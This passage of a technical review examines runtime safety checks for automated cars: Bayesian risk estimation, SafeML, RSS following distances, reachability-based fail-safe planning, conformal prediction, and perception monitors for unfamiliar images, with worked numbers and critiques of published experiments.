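If a pedestrian steps out, the chance that the car fails to stop in time depends on its speed and on the detector:

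| Speed | Detector sound | Detector impaired |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.1% | 4% |
| 30 km/h | 0.02% | 1% |

The car may drive at the higher speed only if its overall chance of failing to stop is at most 0.4%.

Before looking at the monitor, the software calculates the chance that the detector is impaired:

P(impaired) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24

Suppose the monitor raises no alarm. Bayes' rule then gives:

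P(impaired | no alarm) = (0.24 × 0.2) / (0.24 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 0.9) = 0.066

At 50 km/h, the chance of failing to stop is 0.934 × 0.001 + 0.066 × 0.04, or about 0.36%, so the car may continue at that speed. (With an alarm, the chance of impairment rises to 72%. Even 30 km/h would then exceed the limit, and the car would have to slow further or stop.)

Now change one number. Suppose the monitor catches only 50% of impairments instead of 80%:

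| Impairments that trigger an alarm | Chance of impairment without an alarm | Fails to stop at 50 km/h | Fails to stop at 30 km/h | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.6% | 0.36% | 0.08% | 50 km/h |
| 50% | 14.9% | 0.68% | 0.17% | 30 km/h |

The weather and the lens condition are the same in both rows, and the monitor raises no alarm in either. The permitted speed changes when the monitor's detection rate drops below about 76%, so the engineers would need to know that rate quite precisely. If the monitor had detected 18 of 22 impaired test cases, the exact 95% interval would run from about 60% to 95%, which is too wide for them to choose between the two speeds.

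The network assumes that the alarm depends only on whether the detector is impaired, and more data would not fix that assumption if it is wrong. If low sun in fog disables both the detector and the monitor, the missing alarm lowers the estimated risk when the real risk is high. Probability tables cannot cover what Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call "ontological" uncertainty, where a model leaves out something relevant, as distinct from uncertainty that can be expressed as a probability.

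A network for a whole car would need far more tables than this one, and Herd and colleagues consider such a network particularly difficult to build and maintain. They would prefer to apply CUBICS to each component separately and use the detector's guarantee as evidence in the planner's assessment, but they have so far tried CUBICS on only one component.

### SafeML

The monitor in the example needs some way of noticing that the detector may be impaired. SafeML does this by comparing recent inputs with the training data, and *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes the workflow:

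1. Before release, engineers train the model on trusted data and keep that data as a reference.
2. On the road, the software collects recent inputs in a buffer.
3. It measures how far the distribution of the buffered inputs lies from the reference. For image brightness, it could work out what share of the images falls at or below each brightness level, in the buffer and in the reference, and take the area between the two curves. That area is the Wasserstein distance for a single quantity.
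4. It checks by repeated random resampling (bootstrapping) whether a distance this large could be chance.
5. It compares the distance with one or more thresholds. Below the lowest, it accepts the model's output. Above it, the system can ask a person for help or, in a car without a driver, slow down.

*StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022), by the group that introduced SafeML, reports that earlier tests found a correlation between the distance and a classifier's performance. The distance is not itself a probability of error, though, and to convert it into an expected accuracy, engineers would need labelled data covering many values of the distance, including data from fog and dirty lenses. Researchers have proposed ways to automate the tuning of thresholds, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists it as a challenge.

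The buffer makes SafeML slow. Collecting 300 frames at 30 frames a second takes ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres. This delay is acceptable for fog that thickens gradually. But SafeML would probably not flag a single pedestrian in an unusual costume, because she barely changes the distribution of 300 frames.

### SafeML in a simulated platoon

Arshadizadeh and colleagues fed SafeML's alarm into a Bayesian network for a platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven lead vehicle. A neural network reads traffic signs after training on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a set of more than 50,000 photographs in 43 classes. SafeML compares each new image with the training images of the class the network predicted, separately for red, green and blue. By the paper's formula, it raises an alarm if the bootstrap p-value for any colour is 0.01 or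 lower.

The Bayesian network combines the alarm with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensor readings. It then gives probabilities for six states, from S0 (fully safe) to S5 (critical failure of the learned model). In S5, the vehicle should fall back to a reduced form of adaptive cruise control.

Without SafeML, a misread sign could leave S0 as the most probable state even when the vehicle was exceeding the real limit. With an alarm, S5 became the most probable state. The two results tables list sixteen cases, but these contain only four different sets of probabilities:

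| SafeML alarm | Speed within the limit as read | Most probable state | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | S0, fully safe | 42.47% |
| No | No | S3, elevated risk | 31.79% |
| Yes | Yes | S5, critical failure | 54.08% |
| Yes | No | S5, critical failure | 42.49% |

The distances and sensor settings stayed fixed, so the result depended only on the alarm and on whether the speed was within the limit. The 54.08% figure follows from the network's conditional probabilities, whose source Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not explain. They also did not count collisions or other failures to compare it with. The experiment shows that an alarm can change the state the network selects, but not that this makes the platoon safer.

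In the image test's table of results with SafeML, six of the eight alarms were for misread signs and two were for signs the network had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues call the response to these false alarms non-disruptive, but they did not measure its effect on traffic. Because they concentrated on misread images, their results cannot give a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues also show that the pixel values of one misread image cover a narrower range than those of the training images. But a single photograph will usually have a narrower range than a large collection, even if the network reads it correctly, so SafeML may be reacting partly to the comparison of one image with many. Running the same test on a large sample of correctly read signs would settle this. The paper leaves tests on real hardware to future work.

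### Learned risk indicators

Engineers can train a model to predict the risk rating directly instead of writing out a probability table. *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, 2024) does this for a car following another on a simulated motorway. Its models rate severity from S0 to S3, which are unrelated to the platoon's states, and controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control. The best models matched the correct labels about 99.9% of the time.

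However, the labels came from a fixed rule. Patel divided the time to collision and a distance margin into four bands each, and set the severity to the worse of the two. The rule based controllability on the same distance margin and the braking needed to avoid a crash. Patel chose the thresholds by trial and error in simulation. The model received every quantity in the rule as an input, so it could score 99.9% by learning the rule, and a few lines of ordinary code would score 100%.

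The reported accuracy only measures how well the ratings match the rule, so high accuracy doesn't show that they reflect real danger. In one test, the car ahead moved out of the lane, and the severity rating dropped to S0 while the controllability rating went to C3. Patel suggests that the car was adjusting to the open road or reacting to something else nearby. Comparing the ratings with later crashes or near misses would help to show whether C3 was reasonable.

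### Predicted and simulated collisions

Researchers at Vanderbilt University did compare predicted risk with collisions. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, start from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers use to show how threats lead to an accident and which barriers can stop them. In their example, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path. The first barrier is the learned driving model, which should slow the car. If it doesn't, a radar-based emergency brake should. The collision rate is:

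R(collision) = [R(pedestrian) × (1 − p₁) + R(vehicle) × (1 − p₂)] × (1 − p₃)

The first two rates measure how often each threat occurs. The probabilities p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the driving model successfully handles a pedestrian and a vehicle, respectively, and p₃ is the chance that the emergency brake works. If blurred cameras reduce both p₁ and p₂ from 0.9 to 0.8, the predicted collision rate doubles.

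These probabilities change with the conditions. The software checks the three cameras for blur and blockage, uses a separate monitor for unfamiliar images, and accounts for rain and radar failure. Hartsell and colleagues estimated p₂ from 300 runs in the CARLA driving simulator by counting how often the barrier failed under each condition, then used the same values for pedestrians. According to *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), the software stores such estimates in lookup tables for use while driving.

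They then compared the predictions with the collisions in 608 simulated drives. Their baseline was a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average across those drives. The changing estimate fitted the results better, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. This is strong evidence that the estimate carries information about risk, especially since the constant rate had the advantage of being calculated from the same collisions it had to predict. But a difference of 30.9 over 608 drives means that the changing estimate gave each outcome only about 5% more probability on average. It also tended to predict too many collisions when the estimated rate was above one a minute.

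The test was not fully independent, because the probabilities came from the same simulator and apparently in part from the same weather scenes. The car also crashed nearly once a minute, so there were many failures to count. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would find too few failures in a more refined system, and suggest directing the simulations towards rare dangerous conditions.

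The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the time for each driving cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 3 metres in each cycle instead of 0.3.

When the estimated risk exceeds a limit, the software can mark the matching goal in the safety case as invalid and trigger a response, such as stopping the car. In a simulated underwater vehicle, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25 when a thruster lost power and fell to 0.15 after the controller redistributed work among the thrusters. This was a single example, and Hartsell and colleagues were still checking the estimates over more runs.

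A Vanderbilt thesis, *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds these steps into a larger framework. Its software detects when a design assumption no longer holds, such as the assumption that camera images resemble the training data, and identifies the cause. It then estimates the risk and selects a control action to reduce it. The thesis demonstrates the framework in CARLA and on DeepNNCar, a small remote-controlled car. Tests on this car can show that the method works with physical sensors and limited computing power, but not how accurately it would predict the risk a full-sized car poses to a pedestrian in fog.

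## Mathematical guarantees for planned manoeuvres and what they assume

The example car can use an on-board risk estimate to slow down before it meets anyone. Once a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, the software has to check whether the planner's next manoeuvre is safe, and researchers offer mathematical proofs for this task. A typical proof shows that the car will not cause a collision as long as other road users behave in certain ways, the brakes work as specified and the sensors have detected everything relevant. These assumptions have to hold on every drive, although reviewers need to check the algebra only once.

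### A planner with a checker beside it

Many of these methods build on the Simplex architecture, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides into three parts. A high-performance controller normally drives the car, and a simpler, high-assurance controller serves as a backup. A decision module monitors the car's state and the high-performance controller's proposed actions, and switches to the backup when it detects an unsafe action. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

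Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Simplex suits learned planners because the proof covers only the fallback and the switch, so developers can retrain the planner without proving anything about the new version.

The hard part is deciding when to switch, because the fallback must still have room to work. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop. If the checker detects a solid object 15 metres ahead, the remaining 3 metres leave about 0.2 seconds for all the delays in the software and the brakes. With gentler braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 24 metres and the switch comes too late. But if the checker switches very early, the learned planner rarely controls the car. Engineers have to design a new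 switching rule for each system.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes two fallbacks behind the main controller. One still pursues a goal, such as reaching a safe place to stop, and the other only avoids a collision. Each takes over slightly before its own proof would stop applying.

### The following distance in RSS

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, proposed a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that can serve as a switching condition. RSS aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) points out that this is different from guaranteeing that the car will never be in one.

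For one car following another, RSS assumes a very unfavourable sequence of events. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance the front car needs:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) defines the other terms: ρ is the longest time the rear car may take to start braking, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b_min is the braking rate it must then reach, and b_max is the hardest emergency braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the rule requires no gap.

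Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the minimum braking is 4 m/s² and the maximum is 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The required gap is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about two seconds of driving. Much of it comes from the pessimistic assumption about the rear car's brakes. If that car were also assumed to brake at 8 m/s², the required gap would be only 12.8 metres.

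When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response", braking at b_min or harder once the response time is over. The front car may do anything except brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies that this response prevents a collision, for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the definition of a safe distance to other braking patterns.

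The proof takes the speeds as given, though, and on the road they come from perception software. The table shows how the calculated gap changes with one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Gap the formula gives |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Software reads the front car's speed as 22 m/s | 35.1 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Software does not detect the front car | No limit |

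In the second row, the front car is still travelling at 20 m/s, so the calculated gap is 5.25 metres too short. If the events RSS assumes then happened, the rear car would hit the front car at about 6.5 m/s, or 23 km/h. The response time and the braking rate matter even more, and a wet road can change the braking rate within minutes.

Failing to detect the car in front is worse than measuring it inaccurately, because without a detected car the formula can't be applied and the checker would allow any speed.

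### An escape route computed in advance

RSS needs a separate rule for each kind of encounter. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) has developed a more general method, which computes all the places that other road users could reach and keeps the car out of them. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an earlier version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

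Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, explain how the software works in each planning cycle:

1. It receives the planner's intended path and a list of detected obstacles. Any program can supply the path, including a learned model.
2. For each road user, it computes every position that they could legally reach at each moment in the next few seconds.
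3. It follows the intended path to the last moment at which the car could still brake or swerve clear of all those positions. Pek and Althoff call this the time-to-react.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe path, which avoids the same positions and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If it finds such a path, the car may follow the intended path up to the time-to-react. Otherwise, the car continues on the path from the previous cycle, including its fail-safe ending.

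Suppose the example car is travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres from a pedestrian who could step into its lane. In their test car, Pek and Althoff allowed a braking reaction time of 0.3 seconds and limited braking to 4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 28 metres. The car may therefore keep its speed for another 12 metres, or 0.8 seconds. If new measurements show that the pedestrian can no longer reach the lane in time, the software can approve the next stretch. Otherwise, the car starts braking along a path the software has already worked out.

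The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. If it is on a verified path in one cycle, in the next it either gets a new verified path or finishes the old one, which already allows for every legal movement of the other road users. The car therefore always has a safe option. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, also propose storing the current fail-safe path in redundant memory, so that the car could still use it if the computer running the safety check failed.

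The time horizon has to be short. Someone who could be anywhere within a metre of the kerb after one second could be almost anywhere in the street after ten, so a long prediction would treat the whole road as occupied. According to TUM's statement about the 2020 work, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software predicts three to six seconds ahead.

Other researchers have moved this step into the planner. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour has to supply a fail-safe path along with its intended one, and a verifier checks that the fail-safe path is collision-free under worst-case assumptions.

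### Tests on recorded traffic

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, built three critical scenarios from traffic he recorded in Munich: a left turn, a lane change and jaywalking pedestrians. In the left turn, the car had to give way to oncoming vehicles and a cyclist in a separate lane. For about three seconds, the software could not rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle before the cyclist had passed, so its fail-safe path stopped the car at the intersection. As soon as the cyclist had passed, the software approved the turn and the car completed it ahead of the oncoming traffic.

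Pek and colleagues also replaced the planner with one that was unaware of other traffic, and the car still executed only safe paths. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on the quality of the planner. The test is less useful for estimating how many crashes the method would prevent, because a competent planner would propose far fewer unsafe paths.

Pek tested the software in 127 runs with a BMW on a real road surface, and the fail-safe paths kept the car safe in every run. The obstacles were foam dummies or vehicles that existed only in the car's software. Pek did not test the software live among several road users because he considered that unsafe. Neither kind of test could show how a human driver behind the car would react to a sudden stop.

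To find out how often the software would interfere with normal driving, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driving a 17-kilometre route into Munich four times. They then ran the check on the driver's steering and speed choices as if a planner had made them. They report the drive with the most interventions, in which the software did not approve the driver's choices in 101 of 6,157 checks.

Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand and judged that about half of the interventions were justified. Their percentages work out as follows:

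| Why the software did not approve the path | Checks | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Optimisation program failed to find a path | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

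The 101 failed checks came from fewer incidents, because the software ran several checks a second and one situation could fail many in a row. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. That is a small disruption in a 23-minute drive, but it is hard to reconcile with TUM's statement that the simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

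An intervention counts as "justified" here if the situation failed to meet the software's safety conditions, whether or not a crash would have followed. People often drive closer to the car ahead than the rule allows without incident. The recording therefore gives a fair idea of how much the checker would interfere, but not of how much harm it would prevent.

### What the proof takes for granted

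Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the fog, the software computes no possible positions for her, and the fail-safe path can run through where she is standing and would still pass every check. A checker that works from the same list of objects as the planner also misses everything the detector misses, which is a good reason to give it a separate source of information, such as radar.

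Engineers also have to assume limits on how pedestrians move. In the BMW experiments, the limits were 0.6 m/s² for acceleration and 2 m/s for speed. Within these limits, a pedestrian starting from rest covers at most 0.3 metres in the first second, and a child running after a ball could easily cover more. Higher limits would protect the child but enlarge the area that the car has to avoid, so the car would brake more often for people who were only standing at the kerb. The proof holds with either setting, so engineers have to choose between them on other grounds.

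The remaining assumption is that other road users obey the law. If someone breaks a traffic rule, the software can drop that assumption for that person, but only after the violation has become visible. Pek and Althoff say that if a collision happens anyway, the maker can show that someone else broke the rules. This guarantee about blame is valuable to the maker, but an injured person may reasonably care more about preventing the collision.

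They criticise RSS for relying on other road users to follow common-sense rules. Their own method is specified more precisely, but it also relies on how other road users behave.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and describes the link between such guarantees and uncertain perception as a critical open problem. Safety checks usually assume simplified vehicle dynamics and clear-cut signals from other modules, but a learned detector is sometimes wrong.

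### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is one way to include a model in a guarantee when the model is only right some of the time. It works with any model and uses the model's past errors to set a margin that should contain the correct answer at a chosen rate.

Suppose a model forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers take 99 recorded forecasts not used for training and measure how far each one was from the pedestrian's actual position. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and, for a 95% guarantee, pick the 95th. If that error is 1.4 metres, the software draws a circle of radius 1.4 metres around each new forecast, and the planner must keep the car out of it.

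In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the engineers pick the error q with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee, usually called the coverage statement, is

P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. (Ties can only raise this chance.) This holds whatever the quality of the model, but a poor model produces a larger circle.

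The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With only 99 cases, the true coverage of their circle has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, which a larger set would reduce. The guarantee also applies to one forecast at a time. If the car makes ten forecasts a second and 5% miss, it averages one miss every two seconds. To cover a pedestrian's whole path, engineers have to calibrate on the largest error along each recorded path.

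Exchangeability can easily fail on the road. Consecutive camera frames are too alike to count as separate cases, and fog can arrive after engineers have calibrated the model on clear days. Pedestrians may also behave differently from those in the recordings because the margin keeps the car further away from them.

Even if exchangeability holds, a model can meet its average coverage target while failing completely in a rare condition. Suppose 2% of forecasts occur in fog and all of them miss. The model can still reach 95% coverage overall if it covers 97% of the remaining cases.

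Calibrating separately for fog could remedy this, but it requires enough data from fog. The BDD100K images show only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The best available margin is the largest of the 22 errors, which gives coverage of 22/23, or about 96%. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 cases, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999. With fewer cases, the formula would require an unlimited margin, which would prevent the car from moving.

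Engineers can use conformal prediction to enlarge the box that a detector draws around a pedestrian, but this doesn't help if the detector misses the pedestrian and draws no box. They can instead lower the detector's confidence threshold until the expected share of missed pedestrians is below a target. The detector then raises more false alarms, so the car brakes more often for things that aren't there, and the target again limits only the average share of misses.

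Some researchers adjust the safety margin continuously as a model becomes less certain. Zheng and colleagues describe a filter by Yun and Azizan that does this when sensor readings are unlike the training data. They warn that the margin will be too small if the model underestimates its own uncertainty, which is most likely in unfamiliar conditions.

### When stopping is the danger

A checker can only be as good as the fallback it switches to, which for an ADS is usually the minimal risk manoeuvre. Zheng and colleagues formally define a valid fallback as one that reaches a safe final state, typically a standstill, in finite time and stays within the safety limits throughout.

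Hard braking can cause a crash. Pek and Althoff's software does not check for vehicles behind the automated car in the same lane, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. For example, a human driver might be 20 metres behind an automated car, with both travelling at 20 m/s, and take 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 8 m/s². If the automated car also brakes at 8 m/s², the driver runs into it with a speed difference of about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 11 metres.

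A false alarm does little harm if the car brakes gently, but braking as hard as possible may injure someone. If there is a real pedestrian, however, gentle braking may not stop the car in time. The checker has to select a response before the pedestrian's presence is certain. Zheng and colleagues note that a fail-safe manoeuvre may cause a collision when other road users do not follow the assumed rules, and drivers who follow too closely are common.

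Where the car stops also matters. In Pek's left turn, the software could plan a stop only before or after the intersection. In one of the BMW runs, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian into the next lane and stopped there. That is harmless without other traffic, but on a busy motorway it would leave the passengers in a live lane. Pulling over can be dangerous too. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over.

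One solution that Zheng and colleagues review is a "Blind Safe Stop", which uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors when the car's other sensors have failed. It can keep the car on a path planned earlier, but it cannot react to anyone who enters that path. Other systems assume that the area they cannot see contains obstacles, which makes the car cautious and, if the area is large, very slow.

The car also has to detect that a sensor has failed, and many of the methods in the review assume that it does so immediately. A camera that slowly drifts out of alignment gives no clear signal of failure, so the car may switch to the fallback too late or keep switching between the fallback and normal driving.

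### Checkers in makers' own systems

Some makers describe similar arrangements in their own products. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, described a car that runs an end-to-end driving model and a conventional driving program side by side. An evaluator estimates whether the learned model can handle the situation. The model drives when the evaluator's confidence is high, and the conventional program drives otherwise. This design resembles Simplex, but its safety depends on how accurate the evaluator's estimates are, and a proof about the conventional program would not cover the evaluator. Mobileye uses RSS to limit the planning software in its own automated-driving systems.

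Descriptions like these explain how the parts fit together, but not how many crashes the checker prevents. To show that, a maker would have to run the same planner through the same situations with and without the checker, and publish both results. A low crash rate for the whole car would not be enough, because the planner might have avoided crashes without the checker.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, made such a comparison in simulation and found that a Simplex checker left the share of successful trips unchanged at 0.44. But the faults they introduced made the car skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of time, often without risk of a collision. The checker checked for collisions, so it had little to detect, and the result doesn't show whether it can prevent them.

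## Tests of perception monitors and out-of-distribution detection on labelled images

A checker that works from the planner's list of objects cannot protect a pedestrian the detector missed, so the car needs a runtime monitor that checks the detector itself. Researchers usually test such monitors first on labelled images, where they can count how many errors the monitor flags and how many correct results it rejects.

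### Where a monitor gets its evidence

Ferreira and colleagues sort most monitors by the point in the perception software where they take their data.

An input monitor uses only the camera image. The simplest ones compare properties such as brightness and noise with those of the training images. This can detect a failing sensor or a change in the light, but not a new kind of object. Other input monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar one. Because input monitors do not depend on the detector, they are easier to develop separately, but they give no direct sign of which images the detector handles poorly.

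A second group of monitors uses internal activations, the numbers a network computes between the input image and its output. Engineers record the range of these values on the training images, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside it. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer of the network to watch, and results differ between datasets.

Output monitors use the detector's results. Some apply a threshold to the confidence score, and others check whether successive results make sense. For example, a pedestrian who appears, disappears and reappears in consecutive frames probably indicates an error. These checks need little computing time, but according to Ferreira and colleagues, the confidence-based ones seem worse at finding a model's errors than at finding unusual images.

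The remaining monitors check for disagreement between several networks, between repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or between the detector and a second camera or a lidar. A solid lidar return where the detector reports nothing is good evidence that the detector missed an object. Running several networks takes more computing time, and networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. A lidar can't check purely visual information, such as the number on a speed sign.

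Vision-language models, which are trained on pictures with captions, are a newer kind of input monitor. They can score how well a camera image matches a sentence, so engineers can describe a hazard in words ("a person lying in the road") instead of collecting photographs of it, which could help with rare objects. But the score doesn't show whether the car's own detector is working, since the detector may handle a strange image correctly or fail on an ordinary one. Engineers also have to think of the sentences in advance, and a large model may be too slow to run on every frame. The useful test would compare the model's alarms with the detector's real errors, and do the same on the same images for a monitor that needs less computation.

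Published results for all these methods warrant some caution. Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which several monitors did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### Three scores worked by hand

Many monitors calculate a score for each image and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Three of the best-known scores come from image classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image.

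A classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) converts the logits z into shares that add up to one and takes the largest:

MSP = max_k [exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)]

The energy score uses the same logits but does not divide by their total:

E = −ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

A low MSP or a high energy counts as suspicious.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives "pedestrian" a logit of 4, "cyclist" 2 and "car" 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84, and the energy score is −ln 64.7 = −4.17.

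Suppose a second image produces the logits 1, −1 and −2, each three lower than before. The shares do not change, so the MSP is still 0.84, but the energy rises to −1.17. A monitor with an energy threshold of −3 would flag the second image, while a monitor based on MSP would score both images the same. Energy has an advantage here only if the network produces lower logits for images it gets wrong, which researchers have to check for each network.

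The Mahalanobis distance uses internal activations instead:

M = min_c √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

Here h is the list of activations for the new image, μ_c is their average over the training images of class c, and S is their covariance, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The formula measures how far the image is from the nearest class, and counts a deviation more heavily if that activation normally varies little. For example, suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 4. If a new image is 3 units from the average on the first and 4 on the second, the distance is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2, and nearly all of it comes from the first.

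None of the three scores is the probability that the classifier is wrong. Engineers have to choose a threshold to turn a score into an alarm, and to choose it well they have to decide what the alarm is for.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Much of the research on monitors is about out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs that differ from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead flag the images on which the model is wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. Researchers can use the same monitor for either purpose and change only how they score it.

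One of their objections is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened the test images of CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and recorded how often a network classified them correctly:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

This table has no natural point at which the images become "out of distribution" (OOD). One could call a set of images OOD once the accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That definition is clear but does not classify individual images, so it suits slower monitors such as SafeML, which compare batches of images.

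The two targets would differ even with a clear boundary. Suppose a monitor rejects every image brightened by a factor of 3. On 10,000 such images, it would discard 5,520 correct answers. It would also accept all 10,000 original images, including about 630 that the network gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters using three collections of small images (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs). They paired each collection with nine kinds of unusual data: three with new classes, three with blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They ran the resulting 27 out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets through two networks and six monitors.

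The researchers first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the labels to reject every unusual image and accept every ordinary one. When the unusual images showed new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught an even smaller share with altered images and attacks. New classes are the easiest case for the detector because a network can't correctly classify an image whose class is not among its possible outputs.

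The result would probably be much worse on the road, because these tests add an entire second dataset of new objects and a street contains few of them. The network that is right on 93.7% of ordinary images would make about 624 errors on 9,900 of them. If another 100 images showed something new, the perfect OOD detector would catch only those 100 of the 724 errors, or 14%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared the six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they were scored on catching errors or on catching unusual (out-of-distribution) images. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the activations of the training images, was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out at catching unusual images. A developer who chose a monitor from an out-of-distribution ranking could therefore pick one that is worse at catching errors.

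The researchers also improved Outside-the-Box modestly by leaving out the few training images that the network misclassifies, which stretch the monitor's boxes. It then caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%. About 68% of its alarms were correct both before and after, though a statistical test showed a slight decline.

The argument does not depend on the type of image, but the numbers come from older work on small images that each contain one object. A street scene can contain thirty objects, and a detector can find some and miss others, so researchers have to decide how many misses make the result "wrong".

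### Choosing the threshold

Guérin and colleagues left open how a maker should choose the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied this with 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, and the same nine kinds of unusual data. They scored the monitors on the network's errors. For each test they chose the threshold in four ways:

- using ordinary images only
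- adding examples of the threat that the monitor would later face
- adding examples of the eight other threats instead
- adding all nine

A carmaker that knows its cars will drive in fog is in the second position. A carmaker is in the third if it tuned its threshold on blur and glare and hopes the threshold will also work in fog.

Thresholds worked best when Dang and colleagues tuned them with ordinary images and examples of the actual threat. Adding examples of the other threats made them worse. Without examples of the actual threat, using ordinary images alone was better than adding a mixture of unrelated images. But a safety monitor is mainly meant to deal with conditions nobody expected, and engineers would not have examples of those for tuning. If they have enough examples of a condition such as fog to tune the monitor, they could also use them to train the detector.

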